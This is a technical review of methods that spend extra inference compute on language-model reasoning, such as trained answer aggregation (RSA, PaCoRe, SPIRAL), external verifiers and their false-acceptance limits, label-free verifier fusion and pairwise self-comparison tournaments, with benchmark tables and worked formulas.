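Training starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that has already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. This model wrote 24 responses to each training problem in advance. Each training prompt contains a problem and the conclusions of 16 to 24 of those responses, and the model writes a new solution. The reward depends on whether that solution is correct, which is checked with answer keys for mathematics and program tests for code.

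Hu and colleagues wanted problems on which copying the most common answer would fail. For mathematics, they kept only problems with at least one but fewer than 9 correct responses out of 24. For code, the limit was 15 of 24, so most of the programs in a prompt could be right. After 250 training steps, they filtered again, kept the problems that the partly trained model solved only some of the time, and trained for another 450 steps. Only a few thousand of about 717,000 mathematics problems passed the filters.

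Even so, the mathematics filter doesn't guarantee that a vote fails. If 8 of 24 conclusions give the correct answer and the other 16 are spread over ten different wrong ones, the correct answer is in the minority but is probably still the most common. AggLM's definition of a hard set fits the stated aim better because it depends directly on whether the most common answer is wrong.

#### Results

The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens that the model generated per problem.

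| Configuration | HMMT-2025 | Tokens | LiveCodeBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 75.4 | 48,000 | 70.6 | 34,000 |
| PaCoRe, 4 attempts then 1 | 88.1 | 243,000 | 75.8 | 188,000 |
| PaCoRe, 16 then 1 | 92.9 | 869,000 | 76.7 | 659,000 |
| PaCoRe, 32 then 4 then 1 | 94.5 | 1,796,000 | 78.2 | 1,391,000 |

The smallest configuration, which calls the model only five times, achieves two-thirds of the HMMT-2025 gain. The largest beats OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that scored 93.2% with about 16,000 tokens per problem, by less than half a problem out of 30. The 19-point gain over the starting model is more impressive.

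It is hard to tell how much of those 19 points comes from the training, because the comparison is between one answer from the starting model and many from the trained one, so both the model and the procedure change. The training curves partly answer this, since accuracy on both benchmarks rose during training while Hu and colleagues held the procedure fixed at 16 attempts. Voting with the starting model levels off near 86%, so PaCoRe does more than count answers.

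Some of PaCoRe's 7.6-point gain on LiveCodeBench may come from practice on well-chosen problems rather than from learning to combine answers. The researchers also used PaCoRe's training problems for ordinary reinforcement learning on a different model, with no candidate answers in the prompt, and that model's LiveCodeBench score rose about as much, from 66% to 74%. A single-answer score for the trained PaCoRe model would help to settle this, but the benchmark table doesn't include one.

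### Why the starting model ignored other programs

Before PaCoRe training, giving the model more candidate programs barely improved its results on LiveCodeBench. Hu and colleagues found that it largely ignored these programs and solved each problem from scratch, which they call "reasoning solipsism".

Their explanation is that the model can compare math answers more easily than programs. If nine solutions to a contest problem give 42 and three give 17, the model can choose the most common answer. Twelve programs may all look different even if they do the same thing. To use them, the model has to work out what each one does and where it would fail, which may take as much effort as writing a new program.

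As evidence, Hu and colleagues counted words such as "reference", the prompt's label for each candidate, in the model's solutions. In solutions to coding problems, these words almost never appeared at first but became steadily more common during training. The model also became more likely to produce a correct solution when every candidate was wrong. Word counts are a crude measure, since a model can borrow an idea without mentioning its source, but these counts are consistent with the flat LiveCodeBench curve.

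This finding comes from one model and doesn't hold in general for models without aggregation training. In Venkatraman and colleagues' main experiment, RSA raised the LiveCodeBench score of a Qwen model with no such training by seven points. Two differences may explain the conflict. With RSA, the model saw full solutions with their reasoning, and a program is easier to assess with its reasoning than alone. PaCoRe's starting model had also had much more reinforcement learning on problems without candidate answers, the kind of training that made RSA perform worse in Venkatraman and colleagues' experiment.

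### Markovian RSA and the end of the trace

PaCoRe's conclusions are useful only if the model finishes thinking, and on a hard problem an attempt can run out of tokens first. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a variant of RSA that also works with unfinished attempts. Their company, Zyphra, trained ZAYA1-8B to use it. The model has 8 billion parameters but uses only about 0.7 billion per token, so generating many candidates takes little compute.

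Markovian RSA passes on the last 4,000 or so tokens of each reasoning trace, whether or not the trace has reached an answer. "Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The rest works as in RSA, with a pool of 16, groups of four and two rounds of aggregation. The score is the average accuracy of the final pool.

Keeping the ending makes sense because a model usually settles on an approach and pulls its results together there, while the beginning contains more planning and false starts. Using only the endings also keeps prompts short. With up to 40,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, four full traces could take up 160,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for four endings. Doubling the endings to 8,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy, which went from 91.9% to 90.8% on AIME-2025 and from 89.6% to 89.2% on HMMT-2025.

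#### How Zyphra prepared the model

Zyphra included aggregation in two stages of ZAYA1-8B's training. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Many public datasets contain several solutions to each problem, often eight, written by a stronger "teacher" model. Washbourne and colleagues gave the teacher the problem and the endings of a few solutions, and had it write an improved solution for ZAYA1-8B to imitate. They didn't check whether the teacher's solution was correct, so this step also works for problems without an answer key.

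In the reinforcement learning that followed, some prompts contained trace endings from the teacher and others contained endings from earlier versions of ZAYA1-8B. The model wrote one solution per prompt and earned the usual reward for a correct answer or a working program. The training covered only the first round of aggregation, so the model had no practice combining solutions that are themselves aggregations, as it does in the second round when in use.

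#### What it gained

ZAYA1-8B scored 88.3% on AIME-2025 and 82.7% on HMMT-2025 with one answer per problem. Markovian RSA raised these scores to 91.9% and 89.6%, gains of about one and two problems out of 30. It generated about 740,000 tokens per problem.

Markovian RSA did worse with smaller reasoning budgets, so combining several attempts evidently doesn't make up for cutting each of them short. With 8,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, it scored 86.5% and 80.8%, below a single long answer on both contests. With 16,000, the setting Zyphra recommends for everyday use, it scored 88.8% and 87.1%. On AIME-2025 that is half a point more than a single answer, and it used 440,000 tokens.

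Harder problems leave more room for improvement. On APEX-shortlist, a set of very difficult contest problems, ZAYA1-8B scored 32.2% with one answer per problem. Markovian RSA raised the score to 51.8% with 32 attempts per round and eight rounds of aggregation, using 5.5 million tokens per problem.

These numbers are weak evidence about the value of the training, because Zyphra didn't build a version of ZAYA1-8B without it. Washbourne and colleagues ran Markovian RSA on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has no special training in aggregation, and it gained less than ZAYA1-8B. They acknowledge that the two models differ in architecture and in most of their training data, so the comparison isn't controlled. Venkatraman and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence, because the two copies differed only in their training prompts.

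In the report, Markovian RSA raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 65.0% to 69.2%. A hybrid that passed the finished answer to the next round when there was one, and the partial reasoning otherwise, reached 71.1%. A complete program is probably more useful to the next round than the last few thousand tokens of the reasoning that led to it.

### Training the candidates too

The training described so far changes how the model reads candidates, but training can also change how the model writes them. An aggregator needs varied candidates, and ordinary training does not encourage variety because it rewards each solution separately.

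*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains generation and aggregation together and bases every reward on the aggregated solutions. The model writes a pool of candidates, the training program draws several different sets from the pool, and the model writes several aggregated solutions for each set. A set's score is the fraction of its aggregated solutions that are correct. Each candidate's credit depends on how the sets containing it scored relative to the average set.

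Suppose sets of candidates lead to a correct answer 40% of the time on average, but sets containing one particular candidate do so 60% of the time. That candidate gets a credit of 0.2 even if its final answer is wrong, in which case ordinary reinforcement learning would have given it no reward. The candidate may have contained a lemma that the aggregator used.

Hamid and colleagues used SPIRAL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on mathematics and compared it with the same model trained with equal computation by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Under RSA with a pool of eight candidates combined in groups of four, the SPIRAL-trained model scored up to 13.5% higher than the alternatives. With majority voting, the two trained models did about equally well. SPIRAL's advantage therefore depends on a model reading the candidates, as one would expect if training had taught the model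 both to write answers that an aggregator can use and to combine answers itself.

The model's word choices lost variety faster during training under GRPO than under SPIRAL. This lends some support to the idea that ordinary training hurts RSA by making candidates too similar, though varied wording is only loosely related to varied approaches. Like the other methods, SPIRAL trains the model on just one round of aggregation, but its benefit carried over to repeated rounds.

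Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, make a similar case with a method called ParaGator. It rewards the candidate writer for Pass@k, meaning that at least one answer in the set is correct, and rewards the aggregator for its own answer. When every candidate is wrong, Pass@k gives the set no reward, while SPIRAL still rewards it if the aggregator can build a correct solution from parts of them.

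Commercial laboratories may already train their models to combine answers. Hu and colleagues name Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 as systems that reportedly use parallel computation on a massive scale, but note that the technical details are undisclosed. Without knowing how these systems combine answers, one can't use their scores as evidence for or against trained aggregation.

### Has verification only moved?

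None of these methods uses a verifier when answering a question. But AggLM, PaCoRe and SPIRAL were all trained with rewards from answer keys or program tests, as was ZAYA1-8B during its reinforcement learning. A critic can fairly say that these methods still depend on a verifier and have only moved its use to training.

That is true, and it weakens any claim that such models improve without outside judgement. It also applies to plain RSA, though less directly. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that Qwen3 models have already been trained heavily for mathematics contests. Any ability an "untrained" Qwen model has to tell good reasoning from bad may owe much to answer keys its developers used.

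Moving the verifier into training still has practical value, because a developer needs answer keys only for the training problems, which can be old contest questions. Users can then bring problems that nobody has solved. The benefit depends on whether the skill carries over to tasks unlike those in training. Venkatraman and colleagues' result on LiveCodeBench, with no code in the training set, is the clearest evidence that it does. PaCoRe also raised scores on SWE-bench Verified from 29.8% to 34.0% and on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, from 33.3% to 48.0%, without training on either kind of task. Those two comparisons are again with a single answer from the starting model, so they don't isolate the effect of the trained skill. All these tasks have answers that someone can grade, and there is no evidence from work that is hard to grade, such as essays or research plans.

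The same answer keys could instead train a reward model, as Cobbe's team did in 2021. AggLM easily beat a reward model more than 40 times its size, which is some evidence for aggregation, but the comparison was uneven. The reward model dates from 2024, before Qwen3 existed, while AggLM was trained and tested on solutions from the same model. A fairer comparison would use a reward model trained on those solutions too.

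Some of the labels may be replaceable. Zyphra's supervised examples needed none, although they needed a stronger teacher. Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model as a judge to assign rewards. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions without an answer key, training raised its average over five contests from 35.2% to 38.8%. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on problems with known answers, raised it to 43.4%. Giving the small judge the same kind of training brought no further gain. These runs trained the model to solve problems, not to combine answers, so they don't show whether such a judge could train an aggregator.

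## The case for selecting with an external verifier

If answer keys and program tests are worth using in training, it makes sense to use external verification when the model answers questions too. RSA is limited by how well the model can tell good reasoning from bad. An external verifier adds information that the candidate answers may not contain. For example, running a program on an empty list shows whether it crashes, while a model can reread its own code many times without noticing the bug.

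Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove in a simple case that more samples can't supply clues the model lacks about which answers are right. Suppose a problem has ten possible answers, nine of them acceptable, and the model picks one uniformly at random. Its picks are acceptable 90% of the time, but their distribution is the same whichever answer is unacceptable, so further sampling never reveals which one to avoid. The proof doesn't rule out RSA, because a real model's reasoning usually contains clues about whether it is right, and RSA depends on those clues.

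Verifiers also have an advantage when correct answers are rare. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries. An RSA pool of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing a correct candidate, and that candidate must still survive several rounds of rewriting. A vote over a hundred candidates would almost certainly miss it. A proof checker examines each candidate separately, so the number of wrong ones doesn't matter, and the user can keep sampling until one passes. According to *VerifiAgent* (2025), Setlur and colleagues argue more generally that methods with a verifier scale more robustly than methods without one.

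### What each kind of verifier can miss

An exact verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof checker such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It may reject or time out on some correct proofs, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this matters less than accepting wrong ones, since the model can generate more attempts. The bigger risk is that somebody translated the problem into the formal language incorrectly, in which case the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

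Exact checks also take little compute. Sunkaraneni's team tested a model on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, where a short program can confirm that a plan works. Picking a plan that passed the check raised accuracy from 59.5% to 99.0%. Having the model judge its own plans worked equally well but used six times as many tokens.

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, built a checker for questions about cause and effect. A typical question asks which variables a researcher should control for, and several different sets can be right. Correct answers then split the vote, and a popular wrong answer can win. The team gave every selection method the same 1,111 pools of up to eight candidates. The checker's choices were right 42.1% of the time, while voting, a reward model, a language-model judge and the model's own confidence all scored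 below 31%. This external checker had a built-in advantage because it applied the same rule as the grading. On logic puzzles about three people who lie or tell the truth, where the team kept the check and the grading separate, the checker still beat voting, 77% to 50%.

Even this kind of checker is exact only for the conditions its designers included. On questions with a numerical threshold, Vaidya and colleagues' checker gave full marks to 585 of 2,376 solutions, and 51 of those 585 were wrong. No wrong solution passed once the researchers added two missing conditions.

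Program tests are partial verifiers because they check only some inputs and miss errors on the rest. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Partial checks can also be too strict. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that automatic checkers for mathematics often accept only some valid answers.

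Reward models and language-model judges learn what correct solutions tend to look like, so they can miss errors in a solution that looks right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Asking more judges did not help because they made many of the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

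A learned verifier can be much better if its training matches the generator. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a copy of a very small Qwen model to reconstruct the original's reasoning from a problem and its answer. The copy then scored each candidate by how likely its reasoning was, given its answer. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, this raised accuracy from 75.3% with voting to 96.9%. The verifier is only partly external, since it began as a copy of the generator and learned from labelled solutions. Countdown also doesn't require a learned verifier, because a calculator can check the answers exactly.

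### The limit set by false acceptances

Suppose a fraction p of the candidates for one problem is correct. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. A candidate is then both correct and accepted with probability pa, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. If the method returns a random accepted candidate, its chance of being correct is

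$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b},$$

provided that the verifier accepts something. As N grows, that becomes almost certain, so accuracy approaches this value. N does not appear in the formula, and no amount of extra sampling can raise the limit.

For a finite number of candidates, Iyengar multiplies the limit by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one. If s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance of accepting any one candidate, this gives

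$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the limit is 69%, and 16 candidates are enough to get within one percentage point of it. Cutting b to 0.01 raises the limit to 96%. On a harder problem, where p = 0.02, the limit is 16% if b is 0.1 again.

A verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a/b, which is 9 in the first case. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or 69%, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. If the correct answer appears once in a hundred samples, b must be below about 0.9% for the returned answer to be more likely right than wrong. The argument about rare answers therefore holds for proof checkers and very strict tests, but not for most learned judges, since the judges on MATH-500 multiplied the odds by less than two.

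For program tests, b varies widely. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the public tests rarely accepted a wrong program.

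Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which pass the tests are less reliable when a weak model writes them. This can hold even when the weak model has a lower b. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with b = 0.31, a weak one is right 10% of the time with b = 0.015, and the tests accept every correct program. The accuracy limits are then 97% and 88%, because the weak model writes so few correct programs that wrong ones make up a larger share of those accepted. The weak model's limit is also below the strong model's 90% accuracy with a single answer. Stroebl and colleagues found real pairs of models like this, where unlimited sampling from the weaker model could not match one call to GPT-4o.

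More samples can even do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct program, deducted four for a wrong program that passed the tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. Under this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

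A strict verifier can also hurt results when there are few samples. Iyengar analysed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified whose patches went to a language-model verifier. With one patch per task, submitting only those that the verifier rated more likely right than wrong lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit for those tasks.

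### When more samples fool the scorer

Best-of-N usually returns the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random accepted one. Iyengar proves that its accuracy then approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring candidates, which can be higher or much lower than the limit above.

A reward model might give its highest score to a kind of wrong answer that the generator writes once in 1,000 tries. A pool of 10 candidates would have a 1% chance of containing one, a pool of 100 about 10%, and a pool of 1,000 about 63%. As the pool grows, accuracy first rises because a good answer is more likely to be in it, then falls because one of these high-scoring wrong answers is also more likely to be there. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. Stroebl and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Gao and colleagues of how optimizing against an imperfect reward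 model can reduce true performance.

The effect still appears in recent experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, while a more pessimistic selection rule kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that provably removes reward hacking under the paper's assumptions. So overoptimization is a problem with choosing the top-scoring answer, and a developer can reduce it without giving up verifiers. RSA has no separate scorer to exploit, though a persuasive wrong solution may similarly mislead the aggregating model.

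### Selecting patches on SWE-bench

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Pass@1 and coverage a selector can close. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Judges without access to the hidden tests then voted on each patch and compared the surviving patches in pairs. Selection raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single attempt to 76.4%, close to the coverage of 79.0%.

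But the judge was also GPT-5.4 nano, so this headline result comes from self-verification and doesn't support the case for an external verifier. Of the 118 tasks the system failed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight, so even a perfect verifier would have solved only 13 more. Doubling the pool to 16 patches raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

The same team ran smaller tests in which something outside the generator judged the candidates. The scores are percentages. Each pool had eight candidates for the first two tasks and five for the others.

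| Task | Generator | Judge | Single answer | Selected answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder levels | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| GSM-Plus, word problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Public tests | 70.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |

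Voting scored 58.6% on MATH and 66.9% on GSM-Plus, much lower than the outside judge, Qwen3-1.7B. However, the judge generated about 195,000 tokens per MATH problem, compared with fewer than 6,000 for all eight candidates together. It is also a newer reasoning model that may well have solved many of these problems itself. A fair comparison would include the judge's own answers and give voting a similar number of tokens.

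The last two rows are cleaner. On the formal proofs, the judge did not see Lean's verdicts. Using Lean as the selector would have given 32.3%, because the score with an exact verifier equals the coverage. On LiveCodeBench, the generator's own pairwise judgements also reached 75.2%, but they took 349,000 output tokens per problem, more than twice as many as the model used to write the programs, while running the public tests takes none.

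Another experiment tested whether outside information helps without an outside judge. Qwen3.6-27B chose among a fixed set of its own patches, first using only the patches and bug report, then with access to the project's code as well. Access to the code raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%. The same model judged the patches both times, so the gain came from the added information.

### Checking part of an answer

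For many tasks, a verifier can check parts of an answer but not the whole. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on questions about medical images. It breaks candidate answers into claims, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. If nine of 16 candidates call an image a CT scan and seven call it an MRI, a single check confirming that it is a CT scan counts in favour of the nine and against the seven. Because the amount of checking is limited, the method chooses the checks most likely to change which candidate wins.

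In theory, sharing checks across candidates can save a lot of work. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks, one per claim, identify the correct candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

Best-of-Evidence beat a majority vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points across four sets of questions, and the 95% interval included zero on two of them. The judge was a separate and much larger model, but from the same Qwen family as the generator. When it checked individual claims about an image, it was barely better than chance at separating right candidates from wrong ones, though it did better when judging whole answers. Zhang and colleagues also set the weight of each kind of check on the same data they used to measure accuracy, so even these small gains may be overstated.

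### Combining weak verifiers without labels

A developer with several mediocre verifiers could average their scores, but a bad verifier would then count as much as a good one. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a weight for each verifier from how often the verifiers agree, without needing labelled answers.

Suppose three verifiers each accept or reject every candidate, scored as +1 or −1, and their errors are independent. Verifiers can then agree more often than chance only because they both track the truth. The covariance between two of them, a measure of how strongly their verdicts move together, equals a product of two quality scores:

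$$c_{12} = u_1u_2,\quad c_{13} = u_1u_3,\quad c_{23} = u_2u_3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If the covariances are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, the quality scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When half the candidates are correct, these scores correspond to accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. The covariances would be the same if all three scores were negative, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

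Real verifiers share many errors, which breaks the independence assumption. FUSE therefore sets each verifier's cutoff between accept and reject so that the verdicts look as independent as possible, and it can measure this independence without labels too. It then estimates how likely each candidate is to be correct, fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those estimates, and returns the candidate with the highest combined score.

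The table shows results in percent, with 100 candidates per question for the Llama models and 50 for the others. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, IMO Shortlist has modified olympiad problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields.

| Generator | Test | Single answer | Majority voting | Average of verifiers | FUSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
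| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 49.9 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | IMO Shortlist | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | – | 51.4 | 54.3 | – |

The runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama used only reward models as judges, so the judgement was fully external. In the runs with the larger Llama and with Qwen3-30B, the generator was also one of the judges. Seven other models, including the smaller, related Gemini 3 Flash, judged Gemini 3 Pro's answers.

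Gemini's result most weakens the case for external verifiers. Lee and colleagues dropped questions for which Gemini had produced no correct response, so there was a lot of room for better selection. FUSE still gained only 2.2 points, and averaging the verifiers did worse than picking a candidate at random. External verifiers evidently help much less when the generator is about as capable as they are.

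Results for combined verifiers can also depend heavily on the implementation. Weaver, an earlier method that needs a few labels, scored 66.4% on the full GPQA set when Lee's team ran its code. Iyengar picked the candidate with the highest Weaver score in the same public data and got about 43%, no better than picking at random. Neither paper explains the difference.

### No matched comparison with RSA

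Neither these studies nor Venkatraman and colleagues compare RSA with an external verifier on an equal budget. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that AggLM beat a reward model on the same eight candidates, but their test used a trained aggregator and only one round. On ARC-AGI-2, RSA and code-running systems differed too much in cost to settle the question.

LiveCodeBench would suit a direct comparison. One system would write 160 programs and return one that passes the public tests, and the other would use 160 calls for RSA. It would be better to match tokens instead of calls, since RSA's prompts include so many earlier solutions. A third system could run RSA's final programs through the public tests. That combination seems hard to beat where tests exist, because running them takes so little compute.

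### The reply from the aggregation side

Supporters of aggregation can accept most of this and reply that many tasks have no good verifier. Essays and research plans don't come with test suites, and few mathematicians write their proofs in Lean. Best-of-Evidence shows how little of the advantage of selection remains when the only checks available are weak judgements about parts of an answer. In these cases, the realistic alternative to RSA is another language model's judgement, which may not be much better than the generator's own.

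Proponents of aggregation also reply that selection cannot return a correct answer when none of the candidates is correct. This was true of most of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, and of 706 of the 1,333 questions that majority voting got wrong in the hardest medical set. An aggregator might still solve such problems, although a small model seldom does.

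## The case for letting the model compare its own answers in pairs

When a task has no test suite or proof checker, a model can still choose among its own candidate answers instead of rewriting them. Choosing worked poorly in Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, but there the model judged each candidate alone. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that a model chooses much better when it sees two candidates side by side.

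Having the model compare its own answers in pairs is a middle ground between RSA and external verification. It needs no outside judge, and because the model only chooses among existing answers, every correct candidate stays in the pool. RSA replaces its pool in each round and can lose correct candidates, as Singh's team observed on LiveCodeBench.

### Why separate scores fail

In Singh et al.'s version of pointwise scoring, the model rates each candidate from 1 to 10 and the highest rating wins. The model has nothing to compare a candidate with, so an 8 in one prompt may not mean the same as an 8 in another. Models also tend to overrate their own answers, and when most candidates get the top rating, the ratings no longer show which is best.

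One LiveCodeBench problem gives a list of group sizes and a list of numbers, and asks for the first number that divides each size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote 16 programs, four of them correct, then rated 12 of them 10 out of 10. Nine of those 12 were wrong, and one correct program got only a 3. A random pick from the top-rated programs would be right 25% of the time, the same as a random pick from all 16. The program selected by pointwise scoring tried every number for every group, which works on small examples but is too slow on large inputs. With pairwise comparison, the model chose a correct program that searched only the divisors of each size.

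Singh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, candidate i beats candidate j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}},$$

where s_i and s_j are their scores. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so comparisons fix only the differences between scores. The researchers conclude that separate ratings have no common scale. This argument is more convincing for essays than for programs. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a good enough judge could tell which without seeing another program.

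In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise and pointwise judgement on 500 pairs of competition programs. Pairwise judgement was right 86% of the time, compared with 59% for pointwise judgement.

Pairwise comparison can also fail. On another LiveCodeBench problem, only one of 16 programs was correct. Pointwise scoring gave all 16 a 10 and picked the correct one only because it was first in the list, while pairwise comparison ranked it last. On a bug in the web framework Django, the judge preferred an elaborate patch across two files to a short one that worked. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complex answer can look more thorough next to a simple one.

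### How the tournament works

Sixteen candidates form 120 possible pairs, so Singh's team designed a tournament, V1-Infer, that uses only 16, 32 or 48 comparisons. In each comparison, the model reads the problem and two candidates, reasons about them, and rates each from 1 to 10. The candidate with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie.

A win by 9 to 3 should count for more than a win by 6 to 5, so the gap between the ratings r_i and r_j sets the weight of the comparison:

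$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right).$$

The minimum of 0.1 gives ties a small influence. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

where j runs over its opponents and v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The tournament has two phases. In the first, the model compares every candidate with at least two others, so that one unlucky comparison can't decide a candidate's rank. The first pairs are random, and then the algorithm pairs each candidate with the new opponent whose current score is closest to its own. The second phase follows the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. The algorithm sorts the candidates by score and uses the remaining comparisons on neighbours with nearly equal scores, because those results are the hardest to predict and therefore the most informative.

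Here is an invented example with four candidates and six comparisons.

| Phase | Pair | Ratings | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | 6, 5 | A wins | 0.11 |
| First | C and D | 6, 6 | Tie | 0.10 |
| First | A and C | 7, 5 | A wins | 0.22 |
| First | B and D | 2, 8 | D wins | 0.67 |
| Second | A and D | 4, 9 | D wins | 0.56 |
| Second | B and C | 4, 5 | C wins | 0.11 |

After the first four comparisons, D has a tie and a clear win, so its score is

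$$\mu_D = \frac{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.67 \times 1}{0.10 + 0.67} \approx 0.93.$$

A has a score of 1.00, because a candidate that has won every comparison scores 1, however narrow the wins. C has 0.16 and B has 0. If the tournament stopped here, it would return A. But A and D have the closest scores and have not been compared, so the algorithm compares them next. D wins clearly, which raises its score to 0.96 and cuts A's to 0.38. C finishes with 0.37 and B with 0, so the tournament returns D.

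### Results against pointwise scoring

The main experiments used 16 candidates per problem, with the same model writing and judging them. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, pointwise scoring with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.06% and pairwise comparison reached 73.33%, a difference of 12 problems. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pointwise scoring reached 39.4% and pairwise comparison 46.1%. On the 30 problems of HMMT-2025, pairwise comparison gained three problems (10 points) with GPT-OSS-20B and two (6.7 points) with Qwen.

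These tests used the same number of candidates for both methods but more judgements for the pairwise method. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another test with 64 model calls for each method. Pointwise scoring used 32 candidates and 32 ratings, while the tournament used 16 candidates and 48 comparisons. Qwen averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with pointwise scoring and 45% with the tournament.

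That still gave pointwise scoring only one rating per candidate, and averaging several ratings would break many ties. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 64 hard programming problems, each with 20 candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top-rated program was correct 26% of the time with 14 separate ratings per candidate, while the program chosen by pairwise comparison was correct 23% of the time with four comparisons per candidate. Pointwise scoring used 280 judgements per problem and pairwise comparison used 40, so comparison was more efficient but not more accurate in this test.

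Singh's team also tested SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug, then judged them using only the bug report and the patches, without the project's code or any test results. The first patch fixed the bug in 79 cases (26.3%), the patch chosen by pointwise scoring in 85 (28.3%), and the patch chosen by pairwise comparison in 100 (33.3%). In one case, pairwise comparison selected a patch to a parent class that fixed a fault in all its subclasses, while pointwise scoring selected a patch to only one subclass.

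The largest gains came on hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the hard part of LiveCodeBench-v6 rose from 40.2% for a single answer to 63.9% with 48 comparisons. On easy problems, a single answer was already right 99.3% of the time. The choice of pairs also made some difference. Over the whole benchmark, V1-Infer scored 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%, a gap of five problems. Singh and colleagues show a gap of 6.1 points in their conference slides, so the exact difference is uncertain.

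### The direct comparison with RSA

On LiveCodeBench-v6, V1-Infer reached 76% with 16 candidates and 48 comparisons. Singh and colleagues ran RSA on the same problems with Venkatraman and colleagues' main settings (N = 16, K = 4, T = 10), and RSA scored below 76% in every round. This is the most direct evidence that a model can do better by choosing among its answers than by rewriting them.

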